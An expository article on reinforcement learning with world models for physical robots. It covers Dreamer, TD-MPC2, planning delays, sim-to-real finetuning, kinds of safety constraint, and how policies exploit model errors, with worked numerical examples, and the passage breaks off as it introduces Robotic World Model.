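# Robots that learn with world models: keeping training stable and behaviour safe

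## What is the learning loop, and what do stable and safe mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a machine improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself so that later actions score higher. On a physical robot this is slow, wears out hardware and can hurt people. Many researchers therefore have the robot also learn a world model, which predicts what the robot will observe, and often what score it will get, if it takes a given action. The robot can then test actions in the model before physically performing them.

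Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *World Model for Robot Learning*, trace the idea of a world model to the cognitive science and control theory of the 1960s and 1970s. They use the term narrowly. A network that generates plausible video of a kitchen qualifies only if its predictions change with the robot's actions in a way that is useful for control.

### Once round the loop

In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) gave a UR5 industrial arm the task of moving balls from one bin to another. The arm chose an action twice a second.

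At time step $t$ the arm receives an observation $o_t$, made up of a camera image, its joint angles and the position of its gripper. The physical state $s_t$ includes much that the observation leaves out, such as a ball hidden behind the gripper or a person outside the camera's view.

An encoder network compresses the observation, together with the previous latent state and the last action, into a new latent state $z_t$. This compression always loses information, possibly including information needed to act safely. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a fact that determines which action is safe. For example, a hand at the edge of the image may not affect how many balls the arm will grasp, but it can affect which movements are safe.

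The transition model $p_\theta(z_{t+1}, r_t, c_t \mid z_t, a_t)$ takes the latent state $z_t$ and a candidate action $a_t$ and gives probabilities for the next latent state, the reward $r_t$ and the cost $c_t$, where $\theta$ denotes the network's adjustable weights. In the UR5 task, the arm received a reward of 1 for grasping a ball, −1 for dropping it back into the same bin, and 10 for dropping it into the other bin. Wu and colleagues used no separate cost, but for illustration we assume the arm incurs one whenever a force sensor in its wrist detects that it is pressing too hard on something. Feeding each predicted latent state back into the model produces an imagined rollout.

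The policy $\pi(a_t \mid z_t)$ then picks the action, say a small movement to the left. What makes an action good is mostly what follows from it, and the value function estimates that:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \,\Big|\, s_t = s\Big]$$

This is the average total future reward when the robot starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the 10 points for a ball that lands in the other bin 100 steps from now (50 seconds for this arm) count as about 3.7 points. Replacing $r$ with $c$ gives a value function for cost.

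Next, a low-level controller turns the command into motor currents. Delays, motor limits or a safety filter can alter the command before the robot carries it out. The sensors then measure the result, and the robot stores the observation, action, reward and cost in a memory called a replay buffer.

In the last stage, the update, the software trains the world model on stored sequences to correct its prediction errors, then improves the policy and the value function. Wu and colleagues trained both only on imagined rollouts of 16 steps, or eight seconds of arm movement, and used the value function to estimate the rewards after that. Training ran while the robot moved, so the arm did not have to wait.

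Because the stages form a loop, an error in one can spread to the others. Wang and colleagues give a hypothetical case: a robot's latent state loses track of an obstacle hidden from view, the model predicts a clear path, the planner selects it, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop. The next update may then use the data the robot recorded on that run.

### Three uses of the model, and three places to learn

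A robot can use its world model to plan at each step. A search procedure runs many candidate action sequences through the model, the robot executes the start of the best one, and the search begins again from the new observation. Errors in the model then directly affect the motor commands, and the robot has to do the computation while it moves.

Training a policy on imagined rollouts does that computation in advance. The survey *World Models* (2026) calls this background planning. The policy learns from many imagined trajectories, so the robot doesn't need to search at run time. It may not need the world model then either, but Wang and colleagues note that the policy can keep biases it learned from the model.

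The third use is evaluation, in which engineers run a finished policy inside the world model to estimate how well it would do on the robot. *PiL-World* (2026) checks such a model by running the same vision-language-action model (VLA) from the same observation, once in reality and once in the world model, and comparing the outcomes. A VLA is a large pretrained policy that maps camera images and a verbal instruction to actions. The researchers trained the VLA only on successful demonstrations, but trained the world model on failed attempts as well. That seems right to me, because a world model trained only on successes has little basis for predicting failure. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) treats reliability as an evaluator as a separate question, since a model that is useful for generating data, controlling a robot or training a policy may still be an unreliable evaluator.

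Where the learning happens is a separate choice. A robot that learns on the hardware alone updates its policy from real transitions, so every mistake it makes while exploring happens in the real world. When learning happens only in the model, engineers collect data once, fit the model and train the policy on imagined rollouts. The robot doesn't move during that training, but no new data corrects the model when the policy reaches situations the model predicts poorly. The UR5 alternated between collecting real data to fit the model and training its policy in the model, using each improved policy to collect more data.

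### What the model does not know

Predictions can be uncertain because the outcome itself varies or because the model lacks experience. A dropped ball bounces a little differently every time, and more data won't change that. But if the arm has never gripped a wet ball, its predictions about wet balls are guesses that some practice would improve. This second kind is called model uncertainty.

A common way to measure model uncertainty is to compare the predictions of an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately on the same task, for instance from different random starting weights. The predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and spread apart where data are thin. This spread is a warning signal, not a probability of harm, and *BCPPO* (2026), a training method that penalises disagreement among its cost predictors, explicitly does not interpret it as a probability of harm. Networks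 trained on the same data can also make the same mistake, and their predictions then agree despite being wrong.

Distribution shift means that the robot meets situations unlike those in its training data, such as different lighting, a heavier ball or a visitor. A learning robot also causes shift, because each policy change can take the arm to places the old data do not cover. Uncertainty estimates can become less reliable under shift, so they may fail to provide a warning when the robot needs one.

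### Stable training, stable motion, safe learning

Engineers use "stable" for two unrelated things. Training stability concerns the software: the learned quantities stay bounded, and repeated updates do not destroy earlier performance. Motion stability concerns the machine. In the definition that Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give for a robot without disturbances, an intended resting state $\bar{s}$ is stable if every start close enough to it satisfies

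$$\|s_t - \bar{s}\| \le \alpha(\|s_0 - \bar{s}\|) \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0,$$

where $\alpha$ is a continuous, increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. A small push, in other words, leads only to a small excursion. If the distance also shrinks to zero over time, the state is asymptotically stable.

Safety during learning is a third property: the stated limits hold in every phase of training, and not only for the finished policy. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a condition on the policy $\pi_n$ that the robot executes in episode $n$ (an episode is one attempt at the task, from start to finish):

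$$J_c(\pi_n) \le d \quad \text{for } n = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$$

Here $J_c$ is the expected total cost of an episode on the real robot and $d$ is the safety budget. The count starts at zero, so the first policy must stay within budget before the robot has collected any data of its own, which is impossible without prior knowledge. Vignola and colleagues assume a rough model with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy that stays within budget, with some margin, whichever model within that bound is the true one. Many well-known algorithms for learning under constraints guarantee compliance only once training has converged.

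None of the three properties implies another. Suppose the arm is rewarded for balls per minute and not penalised for touching people. Training is stable, in that the value estimates settle and further updates leave performance unchanged, but the finished policy swings the gripper through the space where a colleague reaches for a dropped ball. The motion may also be stable, in which case the arm returns to that same path after someone shoves it aside.

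In another example, the arm holds a fixed position while a hand is trapped beneath the gripper. A position controller behaves much like a spring. With an invented stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, and the hand keeping the gripper 5 centimetres above its target, the arm stays steady and keeps pressing down with 50 newtons. A stiffer controller would hold its position better but press harder.

Behaviour can also stay safe while training is unstable. For example, a value estimate might double with every update until it reaches the millions, in a task where the maximum return is a few hundred points. The policy trained on it then proposes near-random movements. A safety filter between the policy and the motors checks each command, regardless of what produced it, and replaces any that could lead to harm. If the filter works, nobody gets hurt, but the arm learns nothing, and an engineer who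 reads only the accident log would not notice the problem. Wang and colleagues warn more generally that a runtime shield can prevent harm while the defect upstream goes undiagnosed.

### Three kinds of safety requirement

The stated limits can take different forms. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to formulate them. Three kinds matter most for a robot: a limit on expected cost, a limit on the probability of an event, and a rule that must hold at every step.

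An invented example shows how much they differ. Policy A scrapes the rim of the bin harmlessly in every episode and incurs 8 cost points each time. Policy B incurs no cost in 995 of 1,000 episodes, but in each of the other five it drives the gripper into someone's hand, to which the designers have assigned 1,000 points.

| Requirement | In symbols | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of at most 10 points per episode | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t c_t] \le 10$ | Met (average 8) | Met (average 5) |
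| Severe accident in at most 1 episode in 1,000 | $P(\text{accident}) \le 0.001$ | Met (0) | Broken (0.005) |
| Contact force below the injury limit at every step | $F_t \le F_{\max}$ for all $t$ | Met | Broken |

Judged by the budget alone, B is the safer policy and can even count as safe during learning. If the robot ran policies like B through 2,000 training episodes, each episode would have an expected cost of 5, well within budget, but about ten people would have injured hands.

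Budgets are popular because cost adds up over an episode just as reward does, so an algorithm can subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and train on the difference with its usual method. Control engineers rate budgets less highly. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) put them on the weakest of three safety levels, where the system only encourages compliance.

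Even an optimal policy that meets a limit on average damage can far exceed that limit in some episodes. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) describes a toy problem in which one action brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage each time, and another action ends the episode. Under a hard limit of 5 units of damage, the optimal policy causes exactly 5 units and then ends the episode. Under a limit of 5 on expected damage, the optimal policy in the paper chooses the damaging action with probability 5/6 at every step, regardless of the damage so far. It earns the same reward on average, but about one episode in 40 brings 20 units of damage or more.

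Trained policies also show this problem, at least in simulation. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, ran five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, so they provide little evidence about whether a safe average can hide unsafe episodes. Constrained policy optimization gives a clearer example. On one task its average cost was 19, within the budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. It also earned little reward on that task.

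A limit on the probability of an event addresses the tail directly, but its strength depends on the period it covers. Brunke and colleagues define their middle level per time step. If a robot complies with probability 0.999 at each step and violations are independent, it has a 63% chance of at least one violation over 1,000 steps. Wachi and colleagues therefore list a separate version for the whole episode. They also show that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so a budget of 0.01 unsafe steps per episode guarantees an accident probability of at most 1 in 100. This budget can be far stricter than necessary. If each accident lasts 50 steps, it allows an accident in only one in 5,000 episodes. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise find that a suitable cost can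 imply the probability limit without being equivalent to it.

The strictest kind of rule must hold at every step, but checking each step on its own is not enough. Say the arm is moving towards a person's head at 1 metre per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 centimetres to stop. When it is 5 centimetres away, it has not touched anyone, but no command can prevent the collision. Schoellig and colleagues therefore base safety on forward invariance. The robot must stay in a set of states that lies within the limits and that its motion never leaves once inside. Finding such a set requires knowing how the arm moves and brakes. Engineers often mix the kinds of rule, with hard limits on motor commands and softer ones on where the robot may be.

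## How do robots learn with a world model on real hardware?

A robot has to learn how it moves and brakes by moving. To limit the number of real movements, the UR5 arm used the second version of Dreamer, a family of algorithms that train policies on imagined rollouts. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, which follows the same steps.

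### How Dreamer learns

Dreamer's latent state $z_t$ has two parts: a memory $h_t$, which carries information forward from earlier steps, and a code $e_t$, which summarises what the sensors have just measured. At each step one network updates the memory and the encoder then produces the code:

$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, e_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad e_t \sim q_\theta(e_t \mid h_t, o_t)$$

Another network, $p_\theta(e_t \mid h_t)$, predicts the code from the memory alone. Imagined rollouts depend on this prediction because they have no sensor readings to encode.

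Training the world model means reducing three losses on sequences from the replay buffer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p_\theta(o_t \mid z_t) - \ln p_\theta(r_t \mid z_t) - \ln p_\theta(n_t \mid z_t)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{sg}(q_\theta(e_t \mid h_t, o_t)) \,\|\, p_\theta(e_t \mid h_t)\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \mathrm{KL}\big[q_\theta(e_t \mid h_t, o_t) \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(p_\theta(e_t \mid h_t))\big]$$

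The prediction loss is high when the latent state does not allow the model to reconstruct the observation, the reward, or whether the episode continued ($n_t$). The other two both measure the gap between the code from the encoder and the code predicted from memory. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and sg means that training treats the enclosed term as fixed. The dynamics loss therefore moves the prediction towards the encoder's code, and the representation loss moves the code towards something easier to predict. Hafner and colleagues give the representation loss a weight of only 0.1, against 1 for the others. An encoder that produced the same code for every image would be perfectly predictable and useless. (They also switch off either of these two losses once it is small enough, one of several stabilisers in the method.)

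Next, the policy and world model generate the 16-step rollouts, starting from latent states in stored experience. The rollouts consist of compact latent states rather than images, so a single graphics processor can process them in batches of about 16,000.

The value network $v$ learns from these rollouts. Its training target, in the form that Wu and colleagues used on their robots, is

$$R_t^\lambda = r_t + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,v(z_{t+1}) + \lambda R_{t+1}^\lambda\big], \qquad R_H^\lambda = v(z_H),$$

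where $H = 16$ is the last imagined step. With $\lambda = 0$, the target is one predicted reward plus the value network's own estimate of everything after it. With $\lambda = 1$, it adds up the predicted rewards to the end of the rollout and uses the value network only from there. Settings in between average over all the possible cut-off points.

The policy then learns to choose actions that beat the value network's expectation:

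$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\sum_t \Big[\mathrm{sg}\big(R_t^\lambda - v(z_t)\big)\ln \pi(a_t \mid z_t) + \eta\,\mathcal{H}[\pi(\cdot \mid z_t)]\Big]$$

If an action led to a higher return than $v(z_t)$, reducing this loss makes the action more likely. The second term rewards entropy $\mathcal{H}$, which measures how random the policy is, so that the robot keeps trying different actions. Wu and colleagues used this form of the loss for the arms, which choose from a list of movements. For continuous motor commands, they differentiated through the world model to calculate how a small change in the action would change the predicted return. Neither kind of update changes the world model, because a model trained on the policy's objective would drift towards overly optimistic predictions.

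Finally, the robot acts by drawing an action at random from the policy's distribution, without any search. It stores what happened, and the cycle repeats. The randomness matters for safety because Dreamer explores on the real robot as well as in the model.

### Four robots without a simulator

Wu and colleagues trained all four of their robots from scratch, with no simulator or demonstrations, and used the same settings throughout. The action counts below are calculated from the control rate and the training time.

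| Robot | Task | Training time | Real actions (approx.) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree A1, four-legged | Roll off its back, stand up, walk | 1 hour | 72,000 | Walks at the target speed |
| UR5 arm | Move balls between bins | 8 hours | 58,000 | 2.5 objects a minute |
| XArm, a cheaper arm | Move a soft object between bins | 10 hours | 18,000 | 3.1 objects a minute |
| Sphero Ollie, wheeled | Drive to a fixed goal, using a camera | 2 hours | 14,000 | Average distance of 0.15, where 1 is the size of the area |

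The A1 needs a new command every 50 milliseconds, which leaves no time to train a network between commands. Training therefore has to run in parallel with the movement, with one process computing the actions while another updates the networks. On the UR5, parallel training saved time but wasn't essential.

After the hour of training, the researchers began knocking the A1 over with a large pole. Within ten more minutes of learning, it could withstand light pushes and quickly roll back onto its feet after hard ones. The XArm had trained after sundown, and its performance collapsed when sunlight fell across the scene in the morning, then recovered over about five hours. Both robots adapted impressively, but they did so by first failing in the new conditions, which makes this way of learning unsafe.

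The robots also had human help, although they learned "from scratch". A filter protected the A1's motors by removing rapid changes from their commands, and someone moved the robot whenever it reached the edge of the training area. The UR5's gripper opened automatically above the correct bin, and the arm could move vertically only while holding an object. A string tied the object to the XArm's gripper so that the object was less likely to get stuck in a corner. The Sphero reset itself with a burst of random motor commands after every 100 steps. Wu and colleagues warn that many hours of learning wear robots out and may require intervention or repair.

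It is hard to say how much of the success comes from the world model. In the same hour on the A1, soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method without a world model, learned to roll over but not to stand or walk. But on the Sphero, another model-free method did about as well as Dreamer. *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) cites a four-legged robot that learned to walk forward in 20 minutes without a world model. This shows that a world model isn't always necessary, but not that it slowed the A1 down, since walking forward is a smaller task than getting up and then walking.

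### Planning at every step

TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) plans at run time. Its world model learns to predict the next latent state, the reward and the value. It has no decoder, so it never reconstructs images.

The search begins with a batch of short action sequences. Most come from a Gaussian distribution around the current best plan, and the rest from a learned policy. The planner runs each sequence through the latent model and gives it the score

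$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(z_h, a_h) + \gamma^H Q(z_H, a_H),$$

where $R$ is the predicted reward and $Q$ is a value function that takes the last action into account as well as the state. It then shifts the distribution towards the sequences with high scores and samples again. After a fixed number of rounds, the robot executes the first action only. At the next step the planner starts from the previous solution, moved along by one.

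A robot that plans with its world model benefits from a better model immediately, whereas a Dreamer policy changes only after more training. If new data correct the model's estimate of how slippery the floor is, the robot's next plan uses the corrected estimate. But planning takes more computation while the robot is acting. Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2, which plans this way, on 104 tasks, all in simulation, where the physics can be paused until the planner has finished.

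### What delay does to a moving robot

On hardware, the state keeps changing while the robot computes its next action. If planning takes $d$ control steps, the robot executes an action chosen for state $s_t$ when it is already in state $s_{t+d}$.

*RT-HCP* (El Asri, Laiche et al., 2025) measured the effect on a Furuta pendulum, a motor-driven arm with a freely swinging rod at its end. The controller has to swing the rod up and balance it, and the motor needs a new voltage every 20 milliseconds. To avoid gaps, the planner computes several actions at once and stores them in a buffer, and the robot carries them out while the planner computes the next ones. The buffer must hold $\lfloor T/\Delta t \rfloor + 1$ actions, where $T$ is the computing time and $\Delta t$ is the control period.

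| Method | Computing time | Actions in buffer | Real data to solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 (no world model) | 16 ms | 1 | 53 minutes |
| TD-MPC (predecessor of TD-MPC2) | 47 ms | 3 | 33 minutes |
| PETS (planning with an ensemble) | 156 ms | 8 | Never solved |
| RT-HCP | 36 ms | 2 | 20 minutes |

PETS predicted the pendulum's motion more accurately than TD-MPC but never got the rod upright. El Asri and colleagues plausibly attribute the failure to its computing time. But delay may not be the only cause, because they trained each method only once on the robot, and PETS has no value function to estimate rewards beyond its planning horizon.

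The researchers' own method, RT-HCP, had no pretraining. They supplied the equations of a frictionless pendulum, and a small network learned from real data what the equations leave out, such as friction and the pull of a cable. A policy trained on real and imagined data shortens the search by suggesting promising plans. RT-HCP alternates between collecting data on the robot and updating the model and policy. The controller reads the joint angles and speeds directly, so the experiment provides little evidence about delays with camera images.

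A buffer gives the motor a steady supply of actions, but those actions may be based on outdated observations. Suppose the arm from the braking example, which moves at 1 metre per second and needs 10 centimetres to stop, plans like PETS, with eight actions of 20 milliseconds each. If someone leans into its path just after an observation, the planner doesn't receive that information for 160 milliseconds, and its new plan takes effect another 160 milliseconds later. By then the arm has travelled 32 centimetres, and it stops after 42.

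Computing time depends heavily on hardware and settings. *Q-Guided Stein Variational Model Predictive Control via RL-informed Policy Prior* (2025) reports 578 milliseconds per step for PETS on a laptop, 14.7 for TD-MPC and 0.3 for a plain SAC policy. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), TD-MPC2 takes about 21 milliseconds on a fast desktop graphics card. That would be fast enough for the A1 but slightly too slow for the pendulum.

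Sampling fewer action sequences may not speed up planning much. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) reports that cutting TD-MPC2's samples from 512 to 64 barely saved any time, because most of the time went to fixed overhead on the graphics processor. The cut also lowered the return by 22% on one set of simulated tasks and 40% on another. The paper's alternative is to train a fast policy to imitate the planner and run the planner only at selected steps. At one setting, this matched the performance of full planning.

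Another remedy is to run the planner separately from the robot's control loop. In *Real-Time Dynamics-Based Torque-Sampling MPPI for Compliant and Force Aware Manipulation* (2026), a planner with a physics-based model sends a real Franka arm about 166 commands a second. The arm's control loop runs at 1,000 steps a second and holds each command for about six steps. This works when each command is held only briefly, but holding one for 156 milliseconds would be much riskier.

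### Moving the learning into a simulator

The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) ranks methods for improving a deployed robot by how physically risky they are. Learning directly on the hardware is the riskiest, followed by learning inside a safety envelope that an operator or another robot provides, and then learning in a reconstruction of the robot's surroundings. The less risky methods depend more on learned models, and much of the work from 2026 accepts that dependence in exchange for lower physical risk.

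*Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) pretrains the whole world model in a physics simulator. The data come from an expert policy and weaker versions of it, with random disturbances added, so that the model also learns about mistakes and recoveries. On the real robot, planning works much as in TD-MPC2, and real data update only the part of the model that predicts the next latent states. The encoder, reward model and value function stay frozen because, Levy and colleagues argue, they only need to rank states correctly. For example, a peg close to its hole is better than one far away regardless of friction, but the movement needed to get it there depends on friction.

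With 15 to 30 minutes of real data, this method improved performance on two manipulation tasks and two walking tasks on physical robots, while competing methods made little progress or got worse. Data collection alternated with training. If the encoder learned in simulation to discard a detail that matters for safety, training on real data can't recover it while the encoder is frozen. These tasks don't test for that problem.

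Other researchers do more of the learning on the robot. *WorldSample* (2026) combines demonstrations, human interventions and a world model that continues to train on the robot's attempts. It succeeded more often than other model-based methods on four real manipulation tasks, with the largest gains on insertion and assembly. The attempts included failures and recoveries, which seem to have helped the model predict situations that the demonstrations did not cover. In *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates*, a robot learns to make contact with a ball that it sees only intermittently. The world model supplies predictive features to a policy and value function, which learn from recorded interactions rather than from rollouts generated by the model. *AdaWorldPolicy* (2026) adapts to changes in forces or the appearance of the scene, using its world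 model's prediction error as the signal.

Some methods do no training on the robot itself. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trains policies inside a learned video model and then tests them on a real arm, although the test results can be used in another round of training. In *Ep#101* of a robotics podcast, Paxton (2026) presents a similar approach, in which a policy trained in a world model runs on the robot without further training.

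### Does LIFT keep exploration inside the model?

Random exploration is especially dangerous for a humanoid, which can fall over after one bad step. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning*, propose LIFT, which separates exploration from real movement. They pretrain a policy with SAC in thousands of parallel simulations, then train a world model on the stored data. Its core is the standard equation of motion for a robot,

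$$M(q)\ddot{q} + C(q,\dot{q}) + G(q) = B\tau + \tau^e,$$

in which $q$ describes the robot's posture, $M$ its mass distribution, $C$ the effects of its speed, $G$ gravity and $B\tau$ the motor torques. All of these follow from the robot's design. A network learns only $\tau^e$, the contribution of contact and friction.

The policy produces a mean action and a spread around it. According to the paper's main text, the real robot always executes the mean, while imagined rollouts of up to 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, use random actions drawn from the full distribution. However, the pseudocode in the appendix also draws the real robot's actions at random, and the settings listed there include 1,000 "init exploration steps". The main text describes the deterministic version repeatedly and in detail, so the pseudocode is probably loose notation, but the published code is worth checking before relying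 on the claim.

Even if the claim is correct, the safety benefit has only been argued for, not measured. Huang and colleagues varied the pretraining, the type of world model and several settings, but did not compare how often the robot fell with and without random actions. Deterministic actions can also be bad, because every update changes the policy and the robot then tries the new mean action for the first time in reality. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They stopped an episode automatically when measurements such as body tilt exceeded a limit, and an operator could also stop it remotely. The robot then went limp, and its factory walking controller brought it back to the start.

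Most of the evidence for LIFT comes from moving a policy between two simulators. The physical test used a Booster T1 humanoid and three runs with different random seeds. After 80 to 590 seconds of real data, the robot stood more upright and walked more smoothly. The researchers had deliberately weakened the starting policy by removing most of the penalties on energy use during pretraining. Another policy from the same pipeline had already walked on grass, slopes and mud without fine-tuning. The test shows that LIFT can improve a poor policy, which is easier than improving a good one.

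The experiment also took more effort than "minutes of data" suggests. The T1 cannot measure its own height, so the researchers needed a motion-capture system. The robot collected at most 8 seconds of data before each round of training, so collecting 590 seconds took at least 74 rounds. Huang and colleagues report that the process took several hours in total and required frequent battery changes.

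LIFT depends on its model accurately predicting the effects of actions the robot has never tried. In simulation, Huang and colleagues replaced the physics-based model with an ensemble of ordinary neural networks and changed nothing else. The random actions then took the rollouts outside the training data, where the networks predicted physically implausible body heights. The errors in the value function exploded, and the policy never learned to walk.

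## Why do policies exploit errors in the world model?

Wang and colleagues name two mechanisms that can cause the kind of learning failure seen when LIFT used ordinary neural networks. Errors accumulate over an imagined rollout, and optimisation favours actions whose outcomes the model overestimates. The second mechanism leads to model exploitation, in which a policy or planner chooses actions that score well only because the model is wrong about them. A more accurate model helps with both problems, but exploitation can occur even when the model's errors average zero.

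### Small errors grow

Suppose the UR5's world model predicts the gripper's position one step ahead with an error of at most $e$. Suppose also that two grippers that start slightly apart and receive the same command are at most $L$ times as far apart one step later. If the imagined gripper is a distance $\delta_h$ from the real one after $h$ steps, the next step stretches that gap to at most $L\delta_h$ and adds a new error of at most $e$:

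$$\delta_{h+1} \le L\,\delta_h + e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta_H \le e\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}.$$

With illustrative values of $e = 1$ millimetre and $L = 1.1$, the limit is about 16 millimetres after 10 steps and 1.16 metres after 50. With $L = 0.9$, it never exceeds 10 millimetres because the motion shrinks earlier errors. This happens when an arm settles into a commanded position, but not when a humanoid has begun to topple.

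The formula describes a worst case, in which every error pushes in the same direction. But it is too optimistic about the error per step, because engineers usually measure $e$ on data similar to the training data, and the error grows as a rollout drifts away from those data.

### Search finds the errors

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that would all earn the same return in reality, and the model's prediction for each plan has an independent Gaussian error with a mean of zero. The predictions are correct on average, but the highest one overestimates the return by about 3.2 standard deviations. With 10 plans the overestimate is about 1.5 standard deviations, and with a million it is about 4.9.

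This is not always harmful. If the true returns vary as much as the errors do, the chosen plan really is about 2.3 standard deviations better than average, although the model overestimates its return by the same amount.

Uneven errors are more dangerous. Suppose all 1,000 plans are equally good, but 990 are familiar movements whose predicted returns have a standard error of 0.1 points, and ten are unfamiliar movements with a standard error of 1 point. The planner picks an unfamiliar one about 99% of the time.

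The robot also discovers only some of the model's mistakes, because it doesn't try movements that the model wrongly predicts will fail. It does try movements that the model wrongly predicts will succeed, and the data that would correct the model may come from a collision.

### How long should an imagined rollout be?

Shorter rollouts give errors less time to accumulate. Model-based policy optimization (MBPO), the method of *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), starts each imagined rollout from a real state in the replay buffer and runs it for only $k$ steps. The paper calls these branched rollouts and derives a lower limit on the real return of a policy trained on them:

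$$\eta[\pi] \ge \eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi] - 2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^{k+1}\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + \frac{k\,\epsilon_{m'}}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

Here $\eta[\pi]$ is the policy's return on the real system, $\eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi]$ is its return under the branched scheme, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The policy shift $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how far the new policy is from the one that collected the data. The model error $\epsilon_{m'}$ measures how far the model's predictions are from reality when the new policy acts. Both are bounds on a distance between probability distributions that runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

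The first two terms account for starting states that come from an older policy. They shrink as $k$ grows because a longer rollout includes more of what the new policy would encounter. The last term grows with every step taken inside the model. The first two terms add up to $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)^2$, so one more step improves the bound only while $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi > \epsilon_{m'}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy shift of 0.1 and a model error of 0.08, the best rollout length is 23 steps. If the model error is 0.1 or higher, the best length is zero.

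The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows $\epsilon_{m'}$ before running the new policy. Ordinary training controls the model's error only on data from the old policy. The paper also derives a version of the bound that uses this measurable error. In that version, an additional step always adds more error than it removes, so the best rollout length is always zero. The theory therefore supports short rollouts only if the model generalises reasonably well to the new policy.

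The bound is also extremely loose. If rewards are at most 1, the largest possible return at $\gamma = 0.99$ is 100, but in the 23-step example the bound subtracts about 1,955. It shows the direction of the trade-off but provides no guarantee for a particular robot.

Short rollouts also have drawbacks. They rely more heavily on the value function, whose estimates can diverge. *Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (2020) reports that MBPO needs 2.5 to 5 times as many policy updates as SAC, which slows training considerably. The paper's alternative uses one-step rollouts and chooses more varied data for them.

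A fixed rollout length also doesn't suit every state, because a model may predict free movement well for 50 steps but a grasp for only two. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts the length of each rollout to the model's uncertainty. This makes better use of a model whose accuracy varies between states, provided the uncertainty estimate is right.

### Better predictions can mean worse control

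Improving the model's average accuracy may not help the robot. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) named this problem, which arises because the model is trained to predict accurately but the robot uses it to earn reward. In *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Wei, Lambert and colleagues note that predictive accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the resulting actions.

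The UR5's gripper misses a ball if it is more than 5 millimetres off. In the recorded data, 95% of steps are free movement and 5% are grasps. Suppose model A is off by 1 millimetre in free movement and 10 in grasps, an average of 1.45, while model B is off by 3 millimetres in free movement and 2 in grasps, an average of 2.95. Model A's average error is about half of model B's, but a robot relying on model A would miss every ball because the error in grasps is more than 5 millimetres.

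Camera images make the problem worse, since most pixels show things that don't matter. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that a model with limited capacity may learn the background but fail to capture small moving objects, because the background contributes more to the average error.

Hansen and Wang (2026) show this effect clearly in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They use "hallucination" to mean rollouts that look plausible but depart from the real dynamics. They trained a world model on 200 simulated tasks, then fine-tuned it on small datasets that included 50 trajectories from each of ten new tasks. The table shows how well the model predicted images from the new tasks (0 means no better than repeating the last image) and how well a planner performed with it (on a scale from 0 to 1).

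| New data | Prediction (decibels) | Control |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Robot does nothing | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Actions the model predicts poorly | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |

With data from random actions, the model predicted far better than before, even on test data from experts and human players, but the planner performed worse. Each score comes from only three episodes per task, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Hansen and Wang attribute the planner's worse performance to the tasks needing accuracy in a narrow region, which random actions may not cover. Random actions also rarely earn reward, which probably made it harder for the model to learn to predict reward.

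One remedy is to train the model mainly on what affects reward and value, as TD-MPC2 does. However, such a model may discard information about a hazard that never affected the reward.

### Robotic World Model

PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a standard method for training walking robots in simulators. According to the project page from ETH Zurich, PPO needs long trajectories to estimate returns, so rollouts of a few steps are too short. *Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) aims to make long rollouts accurate enough for PPO.

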